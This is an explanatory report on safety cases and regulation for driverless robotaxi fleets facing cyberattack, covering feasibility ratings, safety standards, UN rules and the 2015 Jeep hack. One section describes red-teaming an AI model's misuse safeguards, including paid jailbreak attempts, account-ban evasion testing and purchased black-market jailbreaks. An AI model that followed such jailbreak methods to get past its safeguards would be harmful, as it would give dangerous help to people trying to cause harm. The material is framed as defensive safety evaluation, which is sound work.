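If the rate of attacks stayed constant, six years without such an attack, about as long as Waymo's driverless record, would rule out the first two frequencies with 95% confidence, and only just rule out the third. It would not rule out the last. The operator therefore cannot rely on its record of no attacks if both claims are false. Both could easily be false together, because an intruder who steals a shared signing key may be able to send every car an update that makes it ignore the stop command.

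Withdrawal limits how long the fleet keeps running after a claim has failed. The operator might agree in advance to suspend the service if testers cross from one network to another, or if a drill takes longer than 10 minutes. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026) that developers of automated vehicles should build the safety argument together with the vehicle, then monitor and update it after release. They warn against collecting evidence first and fitting an argument to it afterwards, which they say has already contributed to severe incidents, for instance in aviation.

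If human drivers replaced this fleet for a month when no attack was coming, about eight more people would die in ordinary crashes. An operator that suspended the whole fleet after each minor security report could lose much of the safety gain, so it would do better to suspend only the affected network where it can.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier AI, have begun to use safety cases to address misuse, where a person wants a chatbot's help to cause harm elsewhere. This differs from an attack on a robotaxi, which turns the car itself against the public. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through a case for an imaginary developer. Three of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and the case follows the institute's five-step principles for evaluating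 safeguards.

The case assumes that the AI assistant could give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays a group of attackers, called a red team, to try to get useful answers to these requests from its system. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Each team member's results form a curve relating hours of effort to the number of requests fulfilled.

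The developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for weaknesses. Team members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then converts effort into risk:

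expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they are willing to keep trying, and safeguards lower that chance by using up their time. Suppose a novice must spend two days getting past safeguards for each day of useful work with the assistant. In 30 days, the novice gets only 10 days of help, and so has the same chance of success as someone who spends 10 days with an unprotected assistant.

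The table gives an invented example with 10 attempts a year. Half the novices stop after 30 days and the other half after 90, and each successful attempt kills 1,000 people.

| | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 30 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 300 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 60 |

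The assistant adds 270 deaths a year without safeguards and 30 with them, so the developer could release it with safeguards if the limit were 50. But the red team measured only the time needed to get past the safeguards, and experts had to estimate the number of attempts. If there were 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the protected assistant would add 60 deaths. The break-even calculation for a robotaxi fleet also depends on an unmeasured number of attempts.

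Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be more skilled on average than the novices, to have at least the same resources, and to be paid well for each success. The developer in their example also keeps testing after release, buys black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford, and updates its defences every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

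In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, because novices still needed a long time to carry out their plans. One month may therefore be fast enough in that case, even though experts have jailbroken leading systems within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about threats that develop faster. A hijacked fleet is an extreme case, since the operator would have minutes to respond.

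They acknowledge other weaknesses. They write that some of the model's assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them cautious, and they call it a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. Much of the evidence in the final case is expert judgement, including for the claims that the harmful requests are representative and that the inputs are cautious. The case also covers only novices, so it would not justify a claim about a well-funded group or a state.

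### Criticism of frontier-AI safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but only part of the practice. Many published examples focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. They say an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers should likewise have to account for their choice of training data, training methods and design.

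This criticism applies only partly to the misuse example. Clymer and colleagues continue testing after release and specify what the developer must do if the risk rises. But they begin with a model that already has dangerous capabilities, and their list of safeguards starts with training it to refuse harmful requests. Removing information about weapons from the training data might have made some of those safeguards less important.

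Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. In one published template, a claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient, so a reader has no reasoning to challenge. The York researchers warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

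Earlier critics had similar worries. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer needs only one convincing argument and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that established practice requires engineers to gather evidence and review risks until a system goes out of service. This answers the objection well in principle, but it doesn't show that AI companies will follow the practice. A company that writes its own case under a release deadline has an obvious reason to stop looking for reasons its argument could be wrong.

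OpenAI accepts that AI safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in older industries. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI said that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability. Lee and colleagues add that when a company builds a product on another firm's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so the safety case may no longer describe the version in use.

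### Confidence numbers for security claims

An engineer can test 10,000 relays, count the failures and state a failure rate with a confidence interval. The objection to putting similar numbers on security claims is partly that data are scarce, but also that attackers, unlike relays, react to the result.

In the rewritten fleet case, only the claim about accidents could have an ordinary confidence figure. If the operator still assigned 95% to each of the five claims, the chance that all five were true would be at least 75%, however the claims depended on one another. That 75% would look like a measurement, although it would be based mostly on opinion.

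Avoiding numbers altogether also has a drawback, because a regulator still has to decide whether the fleet may run. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but they advise caution if the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. Netkachova and Bloomfield simulate attacks on infrastructure and calculate the losses, but they want a separate argument that the simulated system, its use and its attackers resemble the real ones.

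That requirement can also expose exaggerated claims about attacks. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to argue that someone could hijack an airliner with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield reply that the simulation was unrealistic and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems.

Engineers can measure how hard an attack is under stated conditions. For example, they can report that Level D testers spent 500 hours trying to reach a second network and failed, and others can check and repeat that result. To claim that the chance of a fleet takeover is 1 in 10,000 a year, they would also need to forecast who will attack and how often. Some engineering standards avoid that forecast by rating how feasible an attack is instead of how often it will happen.

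## Standards that join safety and security

Engineers who assess a car's brakes can follow one international standard for faults and another for attacks. Safety standards mostly measure how often something dangerous happens, while security standards measure how capable an attacker would have to be or how much work an attack would take. A company therefore cannot add the two results to get the total harm figure required for the aggregate net-safety argument.

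### Failure rates and attackers

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety-related electronics. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and each level limits the rate of dangerous failures for a function in continuous use. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, also has levels from 1 to 4, but each describes the attacker a system should withstand.

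| Level | IEC 61508: dangerous failures must be rarer than | IEC 62443: the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in 100,000 hours | casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | one in 1 million hours | simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | one in 10 million hours | sophisticated methods, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | one in 100 million hours | sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

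A safety level and a security level with the same number are not equivalent. A controller could meet safety level 4 because its parts almost never break, and still accept commands from anyone who plugs in a laptop.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well the people involved could avoid that harm. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Under both standards, engineers calculate failure rates only for random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards instead require stricter development methods for it at higher integrity levels.

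ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. Engineers list attack paths, the routes by which an attacker could cause some harm, and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. *Attack Feasibility*, a guide from itemis, which sells software for this work, explains that the rating doesn't use probabilities because attackers "choose the path with the least effort" rather than acting at random.

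### Unintended braking, rated twice

Suppose a robotaxi on a fast road brakes hard with nothing in front of it, and a lorry hits it from behind. The company's engineers rate this hazard ASIL D, for which ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10 random hardware failures per billion hours.

The engineers estimate that faults in the brake controller would cause this braking 4 times in a billion hours, faults in the driving computer 3 times, and faults in the power supply twice. These rates are in the same unit, so the engineers can add them to get 9 in a billion hours, just within the target. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each run 10 hours a day would have one such event about every seven or eight years.

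An attacker could also make the car brake. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the example points that ISO/SAE 21434 offers for rating such attacks. Analysts score five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. A total of 0–13 counts as high feasibility, 14–19 as medium, 20–24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The table applies those points to three invented attacks.

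| Factor (range of points) | Fake pedestrian at the roadside | Device that a passenger connects inside the car | Intrusion through the remote-assistance centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed (0–19) | up to a week: 1 | up to a month: 4 | up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise (0–8) | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the car (0–11) | public: 0 | restricted: 3 | confidential: 7 |
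| Window of opportunity (0–10) | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment (0–9) | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Feasibility | high | medium | very low |

The engineers then combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. All three attacks could kill someone, so their impact is severe. In the standard's example matrix, the fake pedestrian gets a risk value of 5, the passenger's device 4 and the remote intrusion 2. If several paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility among them, so unintended braking has high feasibility overall and a risk value of 5.

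### Why the results do not add up

Engineers can't add an attack rating of "high" to a failure rate of 9 per billion hours. To convert the rating into a rate, they would need to know how many people will try the attack and how often they will succeed. If a fleet in a quiet town faced one attempt a year and an identical fleet in a city with many angry protesters faced 1,000, both would get the same rating, but the expected number of successful attacks would be 1,000 times higher in the city.

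The points can't be meaningfully added across attacks. The three totals sum to 53, which would suggest that braking attacks are extremely difficult, but each extra path gives attackers another way to succeed. The points are an ordinal scale, which ranks attacks by difficulty without measuring how much harder one is than another, so a score of 10 doesn't mean that an attack is twice as hard as one that scores 5.

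Another problem is that severity grades can fail to reflect how many people are killed. In a worked example on headlamps, *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) takes the criteria for safety impact from ISO 26262, as ISO/SAE 21434 suggests. The top grade covers any life-threatening or fatal injury, so one death and 500 deaths both count as severe. The fake pedestrian affects one car at a time, while an intruder in the remote-assistance centre might make the whole fleet brake at once. Yet the fake pedestrian has the higher risk value because it takes less effort. A company that addressed its risks in order of risk value would leave the potentially catastrophic one until last.

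Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, note that safety and security have no widely accepted common definition of risk. They argue that a single combined measure would discard too much information about uncertainty. They consider probability more useful for deciding how much confidence a system needs than for measuring the combined risk directly.

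An analyst can still use one result to inform the other. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes an early method for doing this, SAHARA. Engineers first give each safety hazard an ASIL. They then grade each security threat by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical its effects would be. Threats that could violate a safety goal and score above 2 for criticality go to the safety engineers for further analysis. For unintended braking, this would send all three attacks to the brake designers without requiring a combined score.

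### The British code of practice

PAS 11281 is a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles and the systems around them. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it in 2018 and released the current edition, *Connected automotive ecosystems*, in April 2026. It draws on a method for adding attackers to a safety case by Bloomfield and Stroud, who were among its technical authors in 2018.

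BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018) explains why an ASIL based on random failures may be too low once attacks are possible. An attacker can combine failures that would almost never coincide by chance, such as a car accelerating just as its brakes fail. One flaw can affect a whole fleet. An attacker could also use the car's entertainment system to distract the driver, or set off so many alarms that the driver cannot tell which ones matter. Each of these changes one of the three judgements used to set the ASIL.

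In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher applied the code to an experimental self-driving vehicle and found hazards including unintended braking. The vehicle made an emergency stop whenever its advanced cruise control failed. That is sensible for an occasional fault, but an attacker who could alter the data sent to the vehicle's planning software could trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as in the middle of a junction. They recommended checking that the camera feed was live and its images were good enough. They caution that a commercial vehicle should have stronger protection than their research vehicle.

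A company can follow the 2018 edition's suggestion and choose which level of attacker to withstand, rather than guess how often attacks will happen. The scale has five levels and is much like the one for smart devices in nuclear plants. The company might estimate the risk from attackers up to level 4, such as organised criminals. It would then assume that it cannot keep out level 5 attackers, such as a hostile state, and rely on recovery plans to limit the damage.

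One recommendation is that companies work out how much their finding that a risk is tolerable depends on assumptions about how common, capable and motivated attackers are. This would test the claim that attacks will be too rare to matter, because an operator that assumes one attack a decade would have to show whether the risk is still tolerable at one a year.

The code also warns that a safety feature may bring less benefit than it appears to. A backup system protects against faults but gives attackers another part to attack, so the net gain in safety may be small. A feature that protects one car can also endanger other people. For example, a car that automatically calls the emergency services at the slightest sign of a crash best protects its own passengers, but such sensitivity makes it easier for an attacker to flood the emergency services with false calls.

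Robert Stroud, in slides titled *PAS 11281*, contrasts the code, which recommends particular security controls, with ISO/SAE 21434, which sets out a way to manage risk but recommends no particular controls. Like the International Transport Forum, the code's 2018 edition recommends keeping systems such as entertainment separate from the brakes and not relying on outside services for safety. It adds that safety should never depend on a single component.

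### Other joint standards and standards for automated driving

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), also known as IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Security engineers set up a "security environment", an area with suitable protections, and safety engineers analyse faults within it. Each group can keep its own methods, but the failure rates in the safety analysis hold only while the protections work.

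UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), from the American standards body UL, covers the safety of products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case but sets no numerical threshold for safety. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing automated vehicles. It replaced a 2020 report that included positive risk balance among its aims. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), covers AI in vehicles, mainly machine learning. It describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains.

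The table compares how these documents treat a good average safety record and how they treat attacks on the learned model, the part of the software trained on data to recognise things such as signs and pedestrians.

| Document | Can a good average offset a known vulnerability? | Does it cover attacks on the learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No. Engineers decide what to do about each risk separately. | It has no specific method for them. |
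| PAS 11281 | Not automatically, but the 2018 edition lets benefits influence which risks are tolerable. | Partly. The 2026 edition includes cameras that read road signs. |
| IEC TR 63069 | No. It does not use comparisons with human performance. | No. It concerns conventional control systems. |
| UL 4600 | Not automatically. The developer must address known hazards in the safety case. | It covers machine learning and requires a security plan, but sets no pass mark for resisting such attacks. |
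| ISO/TS 5083 | Not automatically. A better average than human drivers is not the only aim. | It discusses security in general and leaves detailed methods to other standards. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not automatically. The aim is the absence of unreasonable risk. | Its main subject is the model's own errors and weaknesses, not attackers. |

An operator that knows of a flaw in its brakes therefore could not satisfy these documents with a low crash rate alone. But none of them requires a company to fix every known flaw. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company may keep a risk if it records its reasons. The 2018 edition of PAS 11281 says that a company should not adopt a measure whose cost is out of proportion to its benefit, and must record that judgement. The operator can therefore still use its low crash rate as part of the argument. If repairing the flaw meant taking the whole fleet off the road for a month,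 the operator could weigh the extra deaths that human drivers would cause against the benefit of the repair.

Safety standards and security standards can both miss attacks on the learned model. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and the car misreads it, a safety engineer may treat the misreading as a model error, while a security engineer looks for intruders in the network and finds none. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* now includes in its scope a camera reading a road sign, as communication between the car and the outside world, so the code covers forged signs. It does not cover the security of the communication networks themselves.

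A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, deals more directly with attacks on AI. It covers inputs designed to make a model fail and attacks that extract confidential information from it. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Because it covers the cybersecurity of AI in general, a carmaker would still have to work out how a successful attack on the model would affect the car.

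### Criticism of feasibility ratings

Different analysts can give the same attack very different ratings. Breier and Hou compared the three methods that ISO/SAE 21434 offers as examples. One is based only on how close an attacker has to get, and another uses a scoring system for software flaws. Both always rate an attack that requires physical access as very low. A key behind an unprotected service port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a hardened chip, even if the first key opens every car in a fleet. Either method would also rate the passenger's device in the braking example as very low instead of medium.

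The points method distinguishes between those two keys, but it depends heavily on judgements about the attacker. Breier and Hou found that a single type of hardware attack could receive any of the four ratings, depending on who carried it out and whether someone had already published the technique. They also cite complaints from the car industry that the method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts disagree about what "window of opportunity" means.

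Another criticism is that the ratings ignore whether anyone would notice the attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated an attack on a car's lane-keeping system. The car's monitors rarely detected it, yet it received the same risk value as four cruder attacks that the monitors usually caught. They also found that an attacker did not need confidential design data, although earlier analyses of such attacks had often assumed otherwise. Removing that requirement cut the score by 13 points and raised the feasibility rating from low to high, even though the car had not changed.

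AI can change ratings in the same way, because time and expertise are two of the five factors and AI reduces the need for both. Suppose an AI tool cuts the work of breaking into the remote-assistance centre from six months to one, and lets a proficient attacker do what used to require an expert. The time score falls from 17 to 4 and the expertise score from 6 to 3. The total drops from 30 to 14, which moves the attack from very low to medium feasibility and raises its risk value from 2 to 4. An assessment made before the tool appeared would show the old figures until someone repeated it.

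### Why a guessed frequency could be worse

Defenders of feasibility ratings accept many of these flaws but think an invented frequency would have the same ones and make them harder to see. In the braking example, hardware faults account for 9 of the 10 failures allowed in a billion hours. The car would meet the target if an analyst guessed that attacks would add half a failure, but not if the guess were 2. No test could show which guess was right, yet the total would look as reliable as the hardware figures in it.

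A feasibility rating at least rests on stated assumptions that testers can check, such as "up to six months" and "expert". Safety engineers accept a similar compromise for software. They require more careful work instead of claiming to know how often a design mistake will cause a failure.

This argument justifies keeping the two scales separate, but it does not make an old or careless rating more accurate. BSI's 2018 edition recommends updating security estimates more often than safety estimates, for instance when a new tool lets less capable attackers do what only experts could do before. Breier and Hou would not count a component as resistant to a hardware attack until the company has evidence that it is. They also describe a planned specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, under which a company would set a target for how feasible an attack may be after the company adds its defences.

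Such a target would suit the braking example better than a combined total. The company could require fewer than 10 hardware failures per billion hours and, separately, no attack path above low feasibility. The car would pass the first test but fail the second because of the fake pedestrian and the passenger's device, and a lower hardware failure rate could not make up for that.

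## How road-vehicle regulators have treated the argument

Road-vehicle regulators already apply separate tests for attacks, and some also set conditions on the average safety record. They can accept a good average record as sufficient, add other conditions, or decide on other grounds.

| Decision | Treatment of the average | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules, 2017 | Limits it | The cars must do less harm than human drivers, and attacks must not destroy public confidence. |
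| UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity | Bypasses it | The manufacturer must protect against the attack risks it identifies. |
| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | Limits it | The car must match a careful driver and be free from unreasonable risk. |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | Limits it | The cars must match careful drivers, and road safety must improve overall. |
| US Jeep recall, 2015, and draft guidance, 2016 | Bypasses it | A flaw can justify a recall before any criminal exploits it. |
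| US exemptions from vehicle standards | Accepts it, for small fleets | Overall safety must at least equal that of ordinary vehicles. |
| US rule on Chinese and Russian technology, 2025 | Bypasses it | A hostile government could put pressure on the supplier. |
| California freeway order, 2026 | Bypasses it | The cars repeatedly entered construction zones. |

### Germany's conditions for licensing

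In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to draw up guidelines. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the group, which included lawyers, engineers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, set out 20 rules. They have no legal force, but they address both how safe automated vehicles are on average compared with human drivers and the risk that someone will attack them.

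Rule 2 makes a "positive balance of risks" a condition of licensing, so an automated system must be expected to cause at least somewhat less harm than human driving. Under Rule 3, unavoidable residual risks don't count against the cars if the balance is fundamentally positive. The commission didn't specify how much safer than human drivers the cars must be, or what methods could reliably show it.

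Rule 2 also puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, which limits how someone can use average safety to defend a system. The commission followed a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. On that view, nobody may sacrifice one innocent person to save several others. But the commission thought programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user equally, before anyone knows who will be in danger. It compared this to compulsory vaccination.

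By the same reasoning, the invented fleet would be acceptable in ordinary use if it lowered every resident's yearly risk of death. The car in Goodall's example, which saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, would not be acceptable, because it would raise pedestrians' risk from the start.

Rule 14 allows automated driving only to the extent that conceivable attacks would not "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". Read literally, the rule covers any conceivable attack, so a system could fail it because of a sufficiently destructive attack that is unlikely to happen. The invented fleet passes Rule 2 with an average of 100 deaths a year against 150 for human drivers, but it could fail Rule 14 because one attack could kill 5,000 people. Splitting the fleet into 20 separate networks, so that each attack killed 250 people, might satisfy the rule.

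The Ethics Commission was less strict in its commentary. It accepted that nobody can rule out external attacks, and wrote that society's growing dependence on vulnerable digital systems can be justified in utilitarian terms if the risks are deemed low. An operator could cite that passage and argue that attacks will be rare, although Rule 14 contains nothing about rarity.

Public confidence is also hard to use as a limit. After a hack, people might abandon robotaxis but keep driving their own cars, so confidence in "road transport" would remain. A test based on confidence could even favour an operator that hides attacks. Rule 12 gives the public a right to information about new technologies, but this only partly solves the problem, because an operator may be the only one who knows an attack took place.

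Rule 13 is more specific about correlated failure. Under this rule, complete connectivity and central control of all vehicles are ethically questionable unless mass surveillance and manipulation of the cars can be safely ruled out. The commission described an alternative in which each car drives using only the information it collects and stores itself. A robotaxi service falls between the two designs because its cars drive themselves but depend on a company's servers for bookings, updates and remote help.

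The commission also suggested that a car should switch off its automated mode if it is missing a critical software update, which would keep cars with known flaws off the road. An attacker could stop the fleet by blocking the update, though this would usually do less harm than steering the cars.

Germany later turned part of this into law. Its 2021 act on autonomous driving requires manufacturers to show the authorities that a vehicle's electronics are secure against attack, and to immediately report any manipulation they detect.

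### UN Regulation 155 and the duty to treat attack risks

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs the forum where most major car-making countries agree on vehicle rules. Under a 1958 agreement, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approval. The European Union has applied them to all new cars, including human-driven ones, since July 2024.

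A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes by which it finds, assesses and treats risks from the start of development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then has to

1. identify the critical parts and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, including suppliers and outside systems;
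2. protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified, with proportionate measures;
3. test whether those measures work;
4. give the vehicle the means to detect attacks and record evidence of them.

The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has left out a listed threat, failed to protect against a risk it identified, or done too little testing. These requirements do not let a manufacturer offset a known attack risk by showing that the car crashes less often than human drivers do.

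Several of the regulation's provisions address attacks that reach many cars. The listed threats include employees who abuse their access to a company's servers, intruders who break into those servers, and attacks that stop the servers from working. The regulation also defines a vehicle type partly by its electronic design and outside connections, so a single approval covers vehicles that are likely to share the same flaws. That suits the problem better than assessing one car at a time.

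After approval, the regulation requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring vehicles on the road and to respond to threats "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. If the report is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which can lead to withdrawal of the vehicle's approval. Continual monitoring is needed because AI-assisted attacks rose so quickly in the autumn of 2026 that a yearly report alone would be too slow.

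Words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "proportionate" leave much to judgement. The main requirements do not specify how capable an attacker the car must withstand, so two manufacturers could assume very different attackers. They also set no limit on how many cars one intrusion may reach. National authorities could also judge differently, which might encourage manufacturers to apply to the most lenient one. To discourage this, UNECE requires each authority to share its assessment methods and minimum standards at least 14 days before it first uses them, so that other authorities can object.

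The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. This definition clearly covers an intruder on the company's network, but it may not cover someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign or a traffic cone on a car's bonnet, because doing so doesn't tamper with the car's electronics. As with the engineering standards, two sets of rules could each fail to cover an attack on what the car's sensors detect.

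### UN Regulation 185 and the careful driver

The same UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave their expected start as about a month later. But according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months, so it cannot come into force before late January 2027. Experts already call it Regulation 185. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN system of approvals.

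According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central principle of the January 2026 draft is that an automated system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

This benchmark is stricter than the human average, which includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Suppose the overall rate is 10 deaths per billion miles, and such drivers cover 5% of the miles but cause 40% of the deaths. The other drivers then cause 6 deaths over 0.95 billion miles, or about 6.3 per billion. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 8 would be 20% safer than the average driver but about 27% more dangerous than a careful one, so it would have a positive risk balance but miss the UN benchmark. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes also held for deaths, its rate would be 1.8,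 and it would easily meet both standards.

Draft guidance gives manufacturers some freedom in how they apply the benchmark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must explain how they define the careful driver and allow for national differences. They may model a reference driver, specify how a careful driver behaves, or combine methods. The guidance gives no method preference over the others.

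A forged sign that had appeared only twice would hardly affect a comparison of crash rates over millions of miles. To compare behaviour instead, testers can put the car and a careful driver in front of the same sign and see which one brakes. This measures the gap between *S* and *H* directly. Neither method helps much with the takeover of a whole fleet, because no single careful driver could cause or prevent one.

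The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group and is quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the global text. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they doubt a manufacturer's evidence, including its simulations.

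A duty to write a safety case could bring attackers into the argument if authorities insist on it. British officials pointed out in a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs that some of Regulation 185's requirements have no matching provision on how to assess them. Detailed guidance might help, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the forum will not vote on it before March 2027.

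The draft guidance for Regulation 185 largely follows Regulation 155 on attacks. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal on what manufacturers should report. An earlier version listed cases in which someone had compromised an electronic control unit that affects safety. The proposal would extend this to any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit, so authorities could hear of a weakness before anyone used it. It would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the channel used to control the automated system. Most such attacks would probably still be reportable as threats to a control unit, but misuse of a genuine remote command might not obviously fit.

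Monitoring vehicles in service will mainly detect ordinary danger. The European Commission has tested early-warning measures on data from human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Monitoring that distance may therefore reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but it would miss dormant malicious software, because the car would keep a normal distance until the day of the attack.

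The experts are now planning a second phase of work. One British paper separates remote help into four kinds: disabling the automated system, monitoring the fleet, giving a car information, and driving it remotely. It raises the possibility of new requirements for how a car should perform when expected help does not arrive. Waymo's cars had that problem during the San Francisco power cut, and an attacker could cause it by overloading or disabling the assistance centre.

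### Britain's two tests

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes average safety one of two aims. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough. Ministers must frame the principles with a view to making road safety in Great Britain better with these vehicles than without them, and to ensuring that the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

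The hypothetical fleet with 8 deaths per billion miles would improve road safety overall, even though it would fall short of careful drivers. A fleet could also meet the standard for careful driving and make roads more dangerous. Suppose its cars drove better than careful people do, causing 5 deaths per billion miles, but attacks added another 6. Moving travel to that fleet would raise the total from 10 to 11 deaths per billion miles.

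Neither result mentions attackers, but "road safety" is broad enough to include people killed by a hijacked car. If ministers read it that way, they would have to estimate attacks as well as crashes, which would add uncertainty. If they instead left attacks to separate cybersecurity rules, the promised improvement would cover only accidents.

The principles are still unfinished. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on them between June and September 2025, and it planned to bring the full Act into operation in the second half of 2027. It will matter a great deal whether the final statement includes a measurable safety margin, because the Act's wording would allow a fleet only slightly safer than careful drivers, and deaths from attacks could easily cancel out that small advantage.

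### The Jeep recall and American defect law

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards instead of getting each vehicle type approved before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. American regulators therefore usually encounter the argument after the vehicles are on the road.

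In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile phone network while a *Wired* journalist was driving it near St Louis. From a house miles away, they made the car lose power on a highway, and later disabled its brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days. The company said it knew of no real case of anyone hacking its vehicles and called the recall a precaution.

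The operating record alone would have given no reason to act, because malicious hackers had killed nobody in these vehicles and the demonstration did not change their crash rate. The flaw mattered because of the harm an attacker could cause with it. At Consumer Watchdog's highest estimate of one death per 1,000 affected cars, an attack on all 1.4 million would have killed 1,400 people.

The Jeep recall was an easy case, though, because Fiat Chrysler could repair the flaw with a software update and the mobile network could block the route the researchers had used. Owners did not have to switch to something more dangerous in the meantime. The recall doesn't show what a regulator would do if the only remedy were to withdraw a robotaxi fleet that saved lives every month.

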